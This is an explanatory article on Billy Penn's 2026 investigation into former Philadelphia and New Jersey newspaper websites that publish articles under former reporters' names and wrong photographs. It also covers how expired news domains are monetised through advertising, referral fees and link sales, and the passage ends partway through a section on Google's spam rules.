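# Billy Penn's investigation into whether AI runs Philadelphia-area news websites

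## The newspapers behind the four websites

On 11 November 2026 the Philadelphia news outlet Billy Penn published *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* by Julia Binswanger and Violet Comber-Wilen. For months they had watched several websites that carry the names of local newspapers, including Northeast Times, South Philly Review, Lower Bucks Times and centraljersey.com. Former reporters had found their names on recent articles they had not written, beside photographs of other people. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen asked who was writing the articles and whether they were AI-generated.

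Billy Penn publishes only online and belongs to WHYY, Philadelphia's public broadcaster. In December 2015 the local site Philadelphia Neighborhoods counted it in a "new wave of media", two months after the alternative weekly City Paper closed and shortly after heavy layoffs at the Philadelphia Inquirer. WHYY also employs Ken Downey Jr., one of the people whose names appear on centraljersey.com. The day after Billy Penn published its investigation, Andrew Deck (2026) linked to it under the same title at Nieman Lab, Harvard's site about the future of journalism.

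A byline names the author of an article. A news site's author page shows a writer's photograph, biography and list of articles. A domain is a website's registered address, such as northeasttimes.com, and its owner can sell it separately from the newspaper.

A zombie site uses a former publication's name and web address for another purpose after the newsroom has gone. Some rarely post anything new and earn advertising money from nostalgia and search traffic, according to Axios' *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (2023). A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles to attract search traffic. Pink slime, named after a processed beef filler, is partisan or commercial material presented as ordinary local news. The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *‘Pink slime’ sites masquerade as real news* (2024), reported 65 such sites in Pennsylvania and described one almost entirely about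 a single state senator.

A language model is an AI system that writes and rewrites text on instruction. It makes all three kinds of site cheaper to run, but none of them depends on it, and people filled content farms by hand for years.

### The papers and their readers

Northeast Times is a weekly for Northeast Philadelphia. It had served the area for nearly 80 years when WHYY's *Northeast Times bought by Broad Street Media* reported its sale in 2010. In 2008 the News Gleaner, which dated from 1882, closed on the same day as the Northeast Breeze and the Olney Times. Shannon McDonald's *Two NEast papers fold* reported that this left Northeast Times as the only weekly serving the region.

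South Philly Review is the equivalent weekly for South Philadelphia. In 2015 it had a circulation of 57,000, according to Northeast Times. That was more than the 55,000 of Philadelphia Weekly, a better-known alternative paper that covered the centre of the city.

Lower Bucks Times served the suburbs just beyond Philadelphia's north-eastern edge. The local news site LevittownNow reported in *Lower Bucks County Newspaper Is ‘Out Of Print’* (2025) that the paper began as the Trend Midweek, became the Midweek Wire, and later took the name Lower Bucks Times, with separate editions for towns such as Bensalem, Bristol and Langhorne. It covered local government, crime, arts and features.

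Several weeklies around Princeton, New Jersey, shared the fourth site, centraljersey.com. The best known is The Princeton Packet, which dates from 1786. Its sister papers covered Cranbury, East Windsor, Hopewell and Hillsborough. The group had a combined circulation of about 40,000, according to Community News' *Princeton Packet and Town Topics duel in the driveway*. Readers paid for the Packet, while its Princeton rivals were free, according to PrincetonInfo's *Ad Mogul Buys Two Princeton Papers*.

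### How one owner acquired them

In 2010 Northeast Times belonged to Philadelphia Media Network, which had recently acquired the Inquirer and the Philadelphia Daily News. The company sold its community papers to Broad Street Media, a new firm whose principals were the brothers Clifford and Stuart Richner, publishers of weeklies on Long Island, and Darwin Oordt, who had once run the same group of papers. The new owners took over on 15 December. The deal covered 55 publications, including the Star newspapers and My Community Trend, according to *Community Paper Veterans Reclaim Philly Weeklies* (2011) in the trade newsletter PaperChain News. Lower Bucks Times grew out of the Trend Midweek, which was probably part of the same sale.

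Broad Street Media bought South Philly Review and Philadelphia Weekly on 2 February 2015. The announcement, Northeast Times' *BSM purchases Philadelphia Weekly and South Philly Review*, put the group's circulation within the city at more than 260,000 after the purchase. The page is on one of the domains now in question, but outside coverage supports it. In August 2016, PhillyVoice listed both papers, along with Northeast Times and the Star, as Broad Street Media titles. PhillyVoice also reported that Broad Street Media bought City Paper in 2015 and that the paper closed that October.

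The New Jersey papers joined in April 2016, when Packet Media, publisher of The Princeton Packet and centraljersey.com, merged with Broad Street Media, according to the company's own account, *Packet Media parent company ownership changes hands*. Krystal Knapp (2016), in *New Packet Publisher Purchases, Then Shuts Down the Princeton Sun*, called the deal a purchase. The accounts may differ because James Kilgore, the Packet's former publisher, kept a 25 percent stake in the company that operated the paper.

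Three months later, on 15 July 2016, minority investor Richard Donnelly announced that he had bought out Oordt and the others and now owned the whole group. LevittownNow dates the takeover to 2017, but Knapp and PhillyVoice both treated it as complete in 2016. Donnelly's main business was advertising. He had founded Donnelly Distribution in his brother's garage in 1976, and by 2016 it was packaging advertising inserts for nearly 900,000 homes a week, according to Northeast Times' *Advertising executive purchases Broad Street Media community newspaper group*. Free weeklies suited this business because they also went to homes and were funded by advertising. The newspaper group then had about 100 employees and a weekly circulation of more than half a million.

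Donnelly put the papers under a new name, Newspaper Media Group, and bought more. In August 2016 he added the Sun Newspapers, nine community papers in New Jersey. Newspaper Media Group said it would use the Sun's "news and digital acumen" across the organisation. In 2018 it bought the eight Hudson Reporter papers, which brought its total to nearly 60 publications, as Northeast Times reported in *Newspaper Media Group buys Hudson Reporter*.

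The growth came with cuts. Broad Street Media filed for bankruptcy on 31 August 2016, a few weeks after Donnelly bought it. Packet Media, a separate company, was not part of the case. That autumn Newspaper Media Group shut the Princeton Sun, which competed with the Packet. The Packet moved from a building that had housed its own printing press to a 700-square-foot office. The Midweek Wire in Bucks County lost staff in the late 2010s.

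### The papers since 2023

By early 2025 Newspaper Media Group was calling itself Donnelly Media and had stopped printing Lower Bucks Times, whose last print edition seems to have come out at the end of 2024. When LevittownNow reported the closure on 21 February 2025, the paper's website listed it as "out of print", and the company did not respond to questions. Such closures were common in the region at the time. That same month the company behind the Star-Ledger, New Jersey's largest newspaper, stopped printing several titles, as Planet Princeton had reported in *Newhouse kills print editions of Trenton Times, Star Ledger, Hunderdon County Democrat*.

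LevittownNow described Northeast Times and South Philly Review as still operating in February 2025, and in late 2026 both were publishing at another web address, patimes.media. That site has a section for each of them but none for Lower Bucks Times. It also has a page of current issues, a list of places to pick up copies and a form for subscribing to the print edition. On 30 November 2026 PA Times Media published *PA NewsMedia Association opposes Council’s proposed advertising tax*, by the Northeast Times reporter Tom Waring, about a proposed 7 percent city tax. A week later the site's *Fox Chase throws a big holiday party* covered a tree lighting held the day before in Fox Chase, a neighbourhood in Northeast Philadelphia.

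The evidence that the two papers still print comes from their own site, so it is not independent, but it is detailed and fits LevittownNow's account. It also complicates the label "zombie site", because the newspapers that used northeasttimes.com and southphillyreview.com still operate elsewhere. The sites at the old addresses use the same names but are run without the newsrooms. A reader who types in the address that Northeast Times used for years, or follows an old link, can easily mistake the site there for the paper's.

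The move probably took place around the start of 2025. A saved copy of northeasttimes.com still lists local items such as a fundraiser and community awards, the latest from 19 December 2024. Two months later, LevittownNow mentioned a website that the three Pennsylvania papers shared. The icon on that site, patimes.media, has a file path from October 2024. This evidence doesn't show exactly when the newsroom stopped controlling the old domain, or whether it gave up all three Pennsylvania domains at the same time.

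Northeast Times had left its web address once before, in early 2009, when it belonged to the Inquirer's owner and its online edition moved to Philly.com. The old domain kept the archive up to 8 January and a notice directing readers to the new site, as McDonald described in *Northeast Times online taken over by Philly.com*.

The status of the New Jersey papers is less clear. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen write that several print publications "have operated under" the centraljersey.com name, which leaves open whether any still do. They also could not tell which people on the site's author page were current reporters. The three former reporters they quote left between 2018 and early 2023, so the site's list of writers was out of date well before the period Billy Penn examined.

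### Star News Philly

Billy Penn's article is also tagged "Star News Philly", the website of the Star. The Star is a weekly for the River Wards, the old industrial neighbourhoods along the Delaware River that include Port Richmond and Kensington. Broad Street Media acquired the paper in the 2010 sale, and it passed to Donnelly with the other papers in 2016.

An undated saved copy of Star News Philly's front page shows mostly old stories. One described a Kensington activist's run for vice president, which dates it to the 2012 election. Another reported that the developer Bart Blatstein's company had obtained permits to demolish a brewery. Above these were a survey about which cities' football fans most wanted their own team and a notice of night-time roadworks on Interstate 95. The notice has the wording of a press release from the state transport department, and the survey also reads like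 a press release, so the site could have published both without using a reporter or a language model.

The Star therefore has the same corporate origins as the four sites Billy Penn named, but the tag does not show that the same people run it now.

### Who owns the domains now

Binswanger and Comber-Wilen describe the sites as "once connected to local papers" and as having "seemingly gone rogue". The first description is well supported, since all the newspapers behind them belonged to Donnelly's group. The second is more tentative, and the sales history cannot confirm it. LevittownNow named Donnelly Media as the owner of Lower Bucks Times in February 2025, but a newspaper's owner does not necessarily own its domain, and no document in that history shows who held any of the four domains in November 2026.

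The group's structure adds to the uncertainty about who owns the sites. After the 2015 purchase, South Philly Review operated under a company called R.P.M. Philly, while Northeast Times and the Midweek Wire stayed with Broad Street Media. The Princeton papers belonged to Packet Media, which Kilgore partly owned. Because one person controlled all three companies, the four domains may have been sold together. The group could also have sold them separately, or kept them and let someone else publish on them. The nearest precedent is Philadelphia Weekly, a former sister paper. It stopped printing in April 2022, and by late 2023 Paradise Media, a company based in Puerto Rico, owned its site. Billy Penn's article also has a "Paradise Media" tag, which makes the company an obvious lead but doesn't prove that it owns the four sites.

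## What Billy Penn found, and what each finding shows

Binswanger and Comber-Wilen quoted three former reporters for the New Jersey papers, Steven Bassin, Ken Downey Jr. and Andrew Martins, about false bylines and photographs. Their author pages are on centraljersey.com. Bassin and Downey also said that the site had the wrong photograph for a former colleague, Mark Rosman. These four cases are evidence about centraljersey.com, but they don't show that the three Pennsylvania sites also use false bylines.

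Older copies of all four men's author pages survive under gmnews.com, the web address of Greater Media Newspapers, a group of New Jersey weeklies where Martins and Rosman worked. The copies help check what the reporters told Billy Penn. They are undated, so the newest story on a page could reflect when the page was saved rather than when the reporter left. But the newest stories on Bassin's, Downey's and Martins's pages date from about when they say they stopped working there, and three such matches are unlikely to be chance.

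### Steven Bassin and the Messi article

Bassin covered sport for centraljersey.com until January 2023. On 26 October 2026 the site published an article under his name about whether Lionel Messi would attend that night's Ballon d'Or, the award ceremony for the world's best footballers. Bassin told Billy Penn that he did not write it. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen wrote that his byline was appearing "as recently as this week", but the article they linked to was 16 days old when their report was published. Either newer articles also carried his byline or the reporters wrote that sentence in late October.

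His older page, *STEVEN BASSIN, Staff Writer*, is mostly about high-school sport. It covers a county wrestling title for Hillsborough, a girls' winter track championship and a wrestling match between Manalapan and Freehold on 4 January 2023. Nothing on it resembles an article about an international football award.

The byline is therefore false. The headline in the article's web address names the 2026 ceremony and includes the word "tonight", so someone or something wrote the article more than three years after Bassin left. That rules out a technical fault that gave an old article a new date.

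The headline is a question that people might type into a search engine on the evening of the ceremony, and it has no obvious connection with central New Jersey. That suggests the site wanted search traffic. It is much weaker evidence that AI wrote the article, because content farms can operate without AI.

### Andrew Martins and the missing archive

Martins has not written for the papers since 2018, but when Billy Penn published its investigation, his most recent byline on centraljersey.com was on a story dated 30 July 2026 about a 1,150-point fall in the Dow Jones stock index. The last stories on his older page, *Andrew Martins, Managing Editor*, date from just before the election of 6 November 2018. They include one about a Hillsborough resident's arrest over stolen political signs and another about six candidates competing for three school board seats.

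The date is slightly weaker evidence here than in Bassin's case, because the headline of the stock-market story, as it appears in the web address, does not name a year, and a publishing system can attach a wrong date to an old article. The story's subject makes it unlikely that this is an old article by Martins, though. He ran two local weeklies, the Hillsborough Beacon and the Hopewell Valley News, according to the company's notice of his appointment, *Packet Media welcomes Andrew Martins as managing editor of the Hillsborough Beacon*. It would have been odd for either paper to assign him a national markets story.

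Martins also told Billy Penn that his real work was hard to find. He has won four New Jersey Press Association awards, and he said none of the winning articles were on the page and "most of my work is gone". In the older copies, his list of articles ran to at least 102 pages, with six items on the first. If the other pages had about as many, the site once listed about 600 articles under his name.

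The articles could have disappeared for reasons that don't involve AI or bad faith. Publishers often lose material when they move a site to new software. The New Jersey papers had also put at least some older stories at a separate archive address, so some of Martins's work may have moved there. And he won several of his awards at Greater Media, before he joined Packet Media, so those articles first appeared in another company's papers. That can't fully explain the loss, because the older copy of his page lists work from both jobs, including stories from his time as a Greater Media reporter in Jackson. The site later lost much of this work, possibly before the present operators took over.

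Whatever the cause, the missing archive and the false byline together hurt Martins more than either would alone. He was looking for a journalism job when he spoke to Billy Penn. An editor who looked him up on centraljersey.com would have found a stranger's face, a markets story he did not write, and little of his own reporting. Martins also pointed out that the towns had lost part of the record of what happened there.

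### Ken Downey Jr. and the accurate biography

Downey told Billy Penn that he had not been associated with the company for "almost a full seven years". The newest stories on his older page, *KEN DOWNEY JR, Managing Editor*, are from December 2019. They include reports on a 10 December vote approving $35.4 million for Hillsborough's schools and on the police response to a threat at Princeton High School. In November 2026, the top two articles on his centraljersey.com page were from that year, and he said neither was his.

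He also said that the biography on the page looked "pretty accurate". This rules out another journalist called Ken Downey Jr., who would not have the same career. The biography most likely came from the old site, where Downey or a colleague would have written it. The operators would only have needed to leave it in place.

Downey is now managing editor of the Delaware desk at Billy Penn's parent organisation, according to WHYY's *Ken Downey Jr*. Billy Penn disclosed the connection. It does little to weaken the evidence, because anyone could compare the photograph on centraljersey.com with the one on WHYY's site, and Bassin and Martins described the same treatment.

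Downey's older page also shows that an editor's list can include other people's work for innocent reasons. *KEN DOWNEY JR, Managing Editor* lists a health column about postpartum depression by Michelle Kerekes, a counsellor, probably because Downey uploaded it and the software listed it under his account. But Kerekes's name was at the top of the column, so readers could see that she wrote it. Downey was also still on the staff when the column ran. He could not have uploaded the 2026 articles as part of his job, so somebody else must have used his account or assigned his name to them.

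### The photographs

Rosman's photograph is the easiest to judge. Downey described him as an older white Jewish man and said the man in the picture was younger and Black. Bassin independently noticed that it was the wrong person. Rosman had worked for Greater Media since July 1982, according to *Editor named host of Greater Media Broadcast News*, so even if he started at 18, he would now be in his sixties. An old portrait could explain why the man looks younger, but it could not explain the difference in race.

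His older page, *MARK ROSMAN, Managing Editor*, has police reports and planning-board news from January 2023, but it does not show when he left. The only evidence in his case is the photograph, while the other three cases also involve articles.

Billy Penn placed the pictures centraljersey.com used for Bassin and Downey beside portraits from other news organisations, NJ.com and WHYY. The man on Downey's page looked about the right age and wore similar glasses, but he was not Downey.

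These comparisons prove that the photographs are false, but not that an image generator made them. The operators could have taken them from a stock library or from a real person's profile elsewhere. The resemblance to Downey could be a coincidence, since men with glasses are common. It might also suggest that someone chose or generated a substitute using his original portrait as a guide, but that would not easily explain why the operators gave Rosman a picture that nobody who knew him could mistake for him.

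A faulty transfer between publishing systems could also have attached one employee's portrait to another's page. The men pictured would then be other members of staff, and former colleagues might recognise them. Bassin described the people shown as him and Rosman as "totally different people", which is evidence against a simple swap, although he might not recognise someone who joined after he left. The same error would also have had to affect at least four people. That could happen if the software shifted a whole list of portraits by one place, but there is no sign that it did.

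### Text copied from Billy Penn

Binswanger and Comber-Wilen also found sites copying Billy Penn's language almost word for word, according to *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* (Kennedy, 2026), a post on Media Nation, a blog where Dan Kennedy writes about local journalism. Kennedy attributed the copying to "AI sites" without naming them, so it is unclear from his post whether the text appeared on centraljersey.com, the Pennsylvania sites or both.

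Near-identical wording is good evidence of copying if Billy Penn published first. Two newsrooms can report the same council meeting or restaurant opening, but they will not independently write the same sentences about it. The main innocent explanation is that both used the same press release. Billy Penn's reporters were well placed to rule that out, since they would know which sentences their own newsroom had written.

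Copying is weak evidence of AI, however, because a person, a simple program or a language model could produce much the same result. A person can paste an article and change a few words, a simple program can collect text from other sites, and a language model can closely paraphrase an article when asked for light changes.

The finding helps explain how a site could publish local news without employing local reporters. Billy Penn also has a stake in the story, because it was investigating sites that had used its work. Like Downey's job at WHYY, this is a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, and they can easily compare two published texts.

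### Could there be an innocent explanation?

A faulty site migration could have left former employees on the list of authors, kept their biographies, lost their articles and perhaps mixed up their portraits. It cannot explain the new articles, including one about a ceremony in October 2026. Those require a second explanation, such as an error in how the software assigns names.

New articles appeared under the names of at least three former writers, who had left at different times between 2018 and 2023. Someone probably chose the names, or set up a system that distributed articles among the existing accounts. A wrong setting could also put a former reporter's name on new articles. Publishing software often has a default author, whose name appears if an editor forgets to choose one or the site automatically imports articles from a news agency, and an old account could become the default by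 accident. But a single wrong setting would be more likely to put all the articles under one name.

Hired writers are harder to rule out. An operator could pay freelancers to write quick articles about football and the stock market, and publish them under names already on the site. This would explain the dates, subjects and bylines without any AI. The operator might prefer the old names because a reporter with a biography and a long career looks more trustworthy than an unknown freelancer. The bylines would still be false, and the former reporters would have the same complaint.

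The reporters' cases therefore don't show whether a language model or a low-paid human writer produced the articles, since either could write an article for someone else to publish under Bassin's name. AI is still a reasonable suspicion in 2026. Two months before Billy Penn's investigation, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that Brown Brothers Media had bought legitimate news sites and was running them with AI, fake writers and plagiarism. The Philadelphia findings closely resemble that combination, which is a reason to look for direct evidence of AI on these four sites but not a substitute for it.

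It is easier to show that centraljersey.com used the reporters' names deliberately than that it used AI. Accurate biographies could be left over from the old site, and a software error could explain one misattributed article. But errors alone are much less likely to have put new articles and strangers' photographs on the pages of three former reporters. Billy Penn's subheading refers to sites that may be "impersonating authors", and centraljersey.com probably is.

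### The Pennsylvania sites and the operators

Billy Penn's subheading covers the three Pennsylvania sites as well as centraljersey.com. But Bassin, Downey, Martins and Rosman all worked in New Jersey, so their cases are evidence about the Pennsylvania sites only if the same people run all four sites. The newspapers' shared history under Richard Donnelly makes that plausible but does not establish it.

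Paradise Media, which owns Philadelphia Weekly's site, is still the obvious candidate for owner of the four sites. Deck's Nieman Lab item is tagged with the company's name and "zombie sites". Like Billy Penn's own tag, the company tag suggests that Paradise Media is relevant, but doesn't show whether the company owns the sites, once owned them or came up only as a comparison. Kennedy did not mention the company.

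Neither Deck nor Kennedy quoted a response from the sites' operators or cited a result from an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Detectors make mistakes, so a result would need careful handling. A reply from the operators could be more useful. If they named a freelancer who wrote the Messi article, for example, Billy Penn could contact that person. An admission that they used a language model would settle the question for the articles it covered.

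Billy Penn had to ask whether AI runs the Philadelphia-area sites, but Kennedy's post includes a Massachusetts site that discloses its use of AI. The Lexington-Concord Courier discloses on its "About" page that AI writes all its posts, although it publishes articles under the byline "Lexington Concord Courier Staff", which readers could take to mean people. Like the Philadelphia-area sites, the Courier has reused a competitor's work. Maggie Scales, a reporter for the rival Lexington Observer, documented several examples of the Courier picking up the Observer's reporting.

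### From a question to a statement of fact

The headline and subheading of Billy Penn's article are cautious about AI. The headline is a question, and the subheading says that the sites "may be using AI". Both were in the version published on 11 November, and Billy Penn kept them when it revised the article the next day. The tags are less cautious and include "ai newspapers" and "ai slop", a common term for low-quality material made with AI. The article's web address also contains "ai-slop".

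Deck's Nieman Lab item, which kept the question as its title, quoted only the list of sites and the reporters' finding about bylines and photographs on the sites' author pages. It made no further claim about who or what wrote the articles.

Kennedy went further on 13 November, writing that Billy Penn had reported on "an explosion of AI-generated news in the Philadelphia area" and that "AI-generated projects" were faking the identities of real journalists. "Explosion" is a strong word for the handful of sites that Billy Penn named. Kennedy may have found the full investigation convincing on AI, and he was writing about a wider trend in which several publishers do openly use it. But in support he quoted the passage about Downey and the other reporters on centraljersey.com, which shows that the site used false bylines and photographs but does not mention AI.

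## How a newspaper's web address changes hands and earns money

When a newspaper closes or moves to a new web address, links to its articles stay on school websites, local blogs, Wikipedia pages and other newspapers' sites for years. These links keep sending readers and search engines to the old address. Whoever controls that address next gets the visits, so the domain can be worth buying even when the newspaper is not.

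### How a domain changes hands

A publisher registers a domain through a company called a registrar and must pay a small renewal fee to keep it. If the publisher stops paying for a .com address, it usually has a few weeks to renew late, then another 30 days to recover the name for an extra charge. A few days after that, anyone can register the name. Desirable names rarely become available this way, because registrars often auction them during the late-renewal period.

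The Southwest Journal, a neighbourhood newspaper in Minneapolis, lost its web address because its former co-publishers, Janis Hall and Terry Gahan, stopped paying the registrar. Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* (2023) reported that the paper closed at the end of 2020 after 31 years. Hall said they let the domain lapse partly because they had already given their files to the county library.

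By February 2023 the site had new articles about handling raw chicken and the "10 most popular bitcoin casino games". Its owner was Nebojša Vujinović, a Belgrade businessman whose company sold search-engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make web pages rank higher in search results. He told Twin Cities Business that he had owned the domain for only a few days and had more than 1,300 websites.

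A newspaper can lose its old web address while it is still publishing. The News-Reporter in Washington, Georgia, merged with two other papers and moved to a new domain. Its former site then listed an email address at Vujinović's company and published articles about matcha tea, engagement rings and online gambling in Pennsylvania. This is the closest parallel to Northeast Times and South Philly Review, which still publish at patimes.media while other people run sites at their old addresses. A publisher that moves can prevent this by continuing to pay for the old domain and redirecting it to the new one, which also transfers much of the old domain's standing with search engines.

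An owner can also sell a domain directly, with or without the publication, or lease it. Under a lease, the owner keeps the registration and charges another company a fee to run the site or one section of it. Readers would see no difference between a sale and a lease.

Public registration records can narrow the possibilities because they show when a domain was registered. A sale, a lease or an auction held before the name is released normally leaves that date unchanged, but the date resets if the registration lapses completely and someone registers the name again. A recent date for northeasttimes.com would suggest that the previous owner let it lapse, while an old date would leave the other explanations open. The records are less useful for identifying the new owner, because most registrars now hide registrants' names.

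### What the new operator inherits

Search engines treat links as evidence that a page is worth showing. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, gave every page a score and divided that score among the pages it linked to. A page ranked highly if many pages linked to it, especially if those pages had high scores. Google now combines links with many other signals, but a site that covered a neighbourhood for 20 years still has links that a new site would need years to collect. Those links point to the site's address, so they continue to work after the newsroom is gone.

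Most of these links lead to particular articles, so a new operator has a reason to keep the old material online. Axios found decades of archives still on Philadelphia Weekly's site in 2023. The Southwest Journal's new owner kept a few old articles but put fictitious bylines on them. The same motive might explain why centraljersey.com still has author pages for reporters who left years ago. It doesn't explain why most of Andrew Martins's articles have disappeared, since deleting an article wastes the links to it. That makes it somewhat more likely that his articles disappeared by accident or before the present operators arrived.

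An operator also inherits readers' trust. Burton Speakman, a communications researcher at Kennesaw State University, told Axios that zombie sites are a form of disinformation because they trade on a familiar name without providing what people expect from it. Readers' trust matters more for some kinds of income than others. Someone looking for a dentist may well trust a recommendation from what looks like the local paper, but visitors who arrive from a search for casino games may not notice the site's name.

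Operators don't need any connection with the place a newspaper covered. Vujinović said his company was far from the United States, knew little about American local news and would never write any. Kate Knibbs investigated such operators in a series for the magazine WIRED. The largest collection of sites she found belonged to an entrepreneur in Serbia, almost certainly Vujinović, who by then had more than 2,000. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, these included the former addresses of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website. Knibbs also traced the nearly century-old Clayton Register to a separate network, probably run from Poland.

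Vujinović refuses to publish news on his sites, whereas centraljersey.com runs articles about the Ballon d'Or and the stock market that at least look like news. Both approaches can attract search traffic. An article about raw chicken may draw a few visits a day for years, but one about tonight's award ceremony has to draw nearly all of its visits within hours, so a site that relies on topical articles needs a constant supply of them.

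### Selling the visits and the links

Most content farms earn at least part of their income from programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells ad space. The site's owner adds code to each page. When a reader opens a page, the code offers the ad space to an exchange, and advertisers' software bids for it in the fraction of a second before the page finishes loading. Advertisers usually choose an audience and a maximum price instead of a particular website, so their ads can appear beside articles they have never seen.

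Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) described how cheaply an operator can exploit this. DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, had found a network it called AutoBait, whose operators spent less than $2.25 to generate each article page. According to BestMediaInfo's *Inside the AI factory stealing millions from real journalism*, some articles were slideshows with as many as 56 slides and up to eight advertisements on each. A reader who clicked through to the end could pass as many as 448 advertising spaces, and the advertisements in them changed every few seconds.

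AutoBait's sites posed as lifestyle magazines, so they are evidence about costs and advertising but not about old newspapers. Starting a site is cheap too. For 404 Media's *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI* (2024), a journalist hired a freelancer to build a news site that ran on ChatGPT and published 53 articles on one Monday. The journalist also found a small industry of middlemen selling ways to manipulate Google's results.

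With costs this low, the number of sites has grown quickly. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, have identified more than 3,000 AI content farms, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. The total had doubled within a year and was rising by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means adding only about 125 sites a month on average, so either growth sped up sharply or the two companies got better at finding the sites.

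Referral fees are a second source of income. A site links to a shop, casino or dating service using a tracking code, and the company pays the site a commission if a reader buys something or opens an account. One new gambling customer can earn a site more than thousands of ad views. This helps explain why zombie sites of former newspapers so often publish lists of casinos and "best" products.

The third source is paid placement, in which a business pays for an article or a link. The business may not care whether anybody reads it. PageRank made links valuable, so a link from an established newspaper's address can raise the buyer's own site in search results. Google forbids selling links for this purpose unless the site marks them so Google's software can discount them, but unmarked paid links are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. A site with almost no readers can still earn money this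 way, so low traffic is not good evidence that a zombie site is unprofitable.

Some AI-generated local sites charge readers directly. South Shore News, near Boston, sells subscriptions to its coverage of municipal meetings in 19 communities, according to Kennedy. A subscription site needs readers who value the articles enough to keep paying, while a site funded by advertising only needs them to click once.

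### Philadelphia Weekly after Paradise Media bought it

Philadelphia Weekly began in 1971 as the Welcomat. It belonged to the same group as Northeast Times from 2015, and it changed owners several times in the decade before Axios wrote about it in 2023. In 2020 it tried to become a conservative paper, but that failed and it soon returned to the left-leaning coverage it was known for.

Paradise Media, a digital marketing company, bought it about two years before the Axios report. That would put the sale around late 2021, months before the last print edition in April 2022. If so, Paradise bought a working newspaper rather than an abandoned web address. Anthony Hennen, a former executive editor, recalled that the paper lost editorial independence under its new owner. He said Paradise was not in the business of journalism and did not seem to want to be.

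By 2023 the site was publishing advice about sex and escort services alongside "best of" lists of local dentists, thrift stores and cheesesteaks. One headline was "So, My Brother Joined a Sex Dungeon", and another post, apparently in German, advertised escort sites in Switzerland. The site rarely published new material. It still listed several writers who no longer worked there, which is also true of centraljersey.com.

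The subjects suggest referral fees or paid placements more than advertising. Many large advertisers refuse to appear beside sexual material, and a site that seldom publishes cannot attract much topical search traffic. A German-language post about Switzerland is no use to Philadelphia readers but could help a business that wants a link from an old American newspaper. Axios did not establish who, if anyone, paid for these posts, and neither Paradise nor Philadelphia Weekly answered its questions.

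Paradise had done something similar with The Believer, a respected literary magazine it had bought in Nevada. In 2022 it published a list there of the best "hookup sites." After an uproar, the magazine's original publisher, McSweeney's, bought it back. Paradise also owned the websites Sex Toy Collective and managementhelp.org.

A marketing company bought Philadelphia Weekly, which had once belonged to Richard Donnelly's group, and kept its name and archive for a different business. This doesn't show that Donnelly sold the paper to Paradise, because it also changed hands at other times. No source shows that Paradise owns any of the four sites.

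The material on the sites is a slight reason for doubt. Philadelphia Weekly rarely posted in 2023, and its posts tended to be about escort services, whereas the known false bylines on centraljersey.com were on topical articles about football and the stock market. But language models made frequent publishing much cheaper over the next three years, so a company that posted occasionally in 2023 could easily have changed its methods by 2026.

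### Brown Brothers Media

The best-documented recent example of the business is Brown Brothers Media, which the technology news site Futurism investigated in September 2026. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded it in the early 2020s and based themselves in Vietnam. At first it ran a few brands, several of which the brothers had started themselves, such as Ideapod and Hack Spirit. Harrison Dupré (2026) explained in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company bought more sites as it automated more of its writing. The purchases ranged from established news sites to hobbyists' blogs.

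They included Space Daily, the technology site Silicon Canals and VegOut, a guide to vegan food. VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, ran it for about ten years before selling it in the summer of 2025. AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"* quotes her as saying the new owners "turned it into just another AI-written content website". Whoever sold or gave up the Philadelphia domains may also have acted in good faith and had no say in what happened next.

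Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of new articles a month across the network. In 2025 Brown Brothers Media claimed that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. Outsiders can't easily check the figure without the sites' internal data, and the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate it. If it is roughly right, the network got more page views than the American public broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as the Washington Post, according to AV Club.

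When the two reporters started asking questions, the company began deleting large amounts of material. It admitted to varying degrees that it used AI to assist its writing, but Harrison Dupré and Christian concluded that AI had generated much of the content entirely. The deletions don't show which account is right, since a company might remove articles because they are fabricated or because its lawyers advise caution while reporters are looking. But the deletions make the company's account harder to check, because readers can no longer see everything it published.

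By 30 September, less than two weeks after the investigation came out, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing "for now", according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). The company still had its domains, and a pause costs little when there are few staff writers to pay.

The example below uses the 50 million page views to estimate roughly what such a network might earn from advertising alone. It assumes that each thousand page views brings in $5 after the advertising companies take their share, and that articles cost as much as AutoBait's did.

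| Item | Monthly figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 50,000,000 | Claimed by the company |
| Income per 1,000 page views | $5 | Assumed |
| Advertising income | $250,000 | 50,000 × $5 |
| New articles | 5,000 | Assumed, from a count of "many thousands" |
| Cost per article | $2.25 | Assumed, from AutoBait's upper figure |
| Cost of articles | $11,250 | 5,000 × $2.25 |
| Income less cost of articles | $238,750 | Before hosting, other staff and the price of the sites |

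The result depends mostly on the advertising rate. At an assumed $1 per thousand views, income falls to $50,000 a month, which leaves $38,750 after paying for articles. The cost of the articles matters much less. Even at ten times the price, they would take up less than half of the $250,000.

The same assumptions show why this business is easier than local reporting. At $5 per thousand views, an article that costs $2.25 pays for itself after 450 views. If a reporter costs an assumed $200 a day and spends a day on a school board meeting, the story needs 40,000 views. Hillsborough, whose school board Martins and Ken Downey Jr. covered, has about 43,000 residents. Web advertising alone could never have paid for that reporting, which is one reason the papers depended on print.

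### Google's rules and how it enforces them

In March 2024 Google announced three new rules against practices that overlap with this business. If a site breaks any of them, Google can rank it lower or remove it from search results, either automatically or after an employee reviews the site.

*Expired domain abuse* means buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content of little value to readers. Google's examples include casino content on a former primary school's site. The Southwest Journal's site in 2023 would have closely fit this description.

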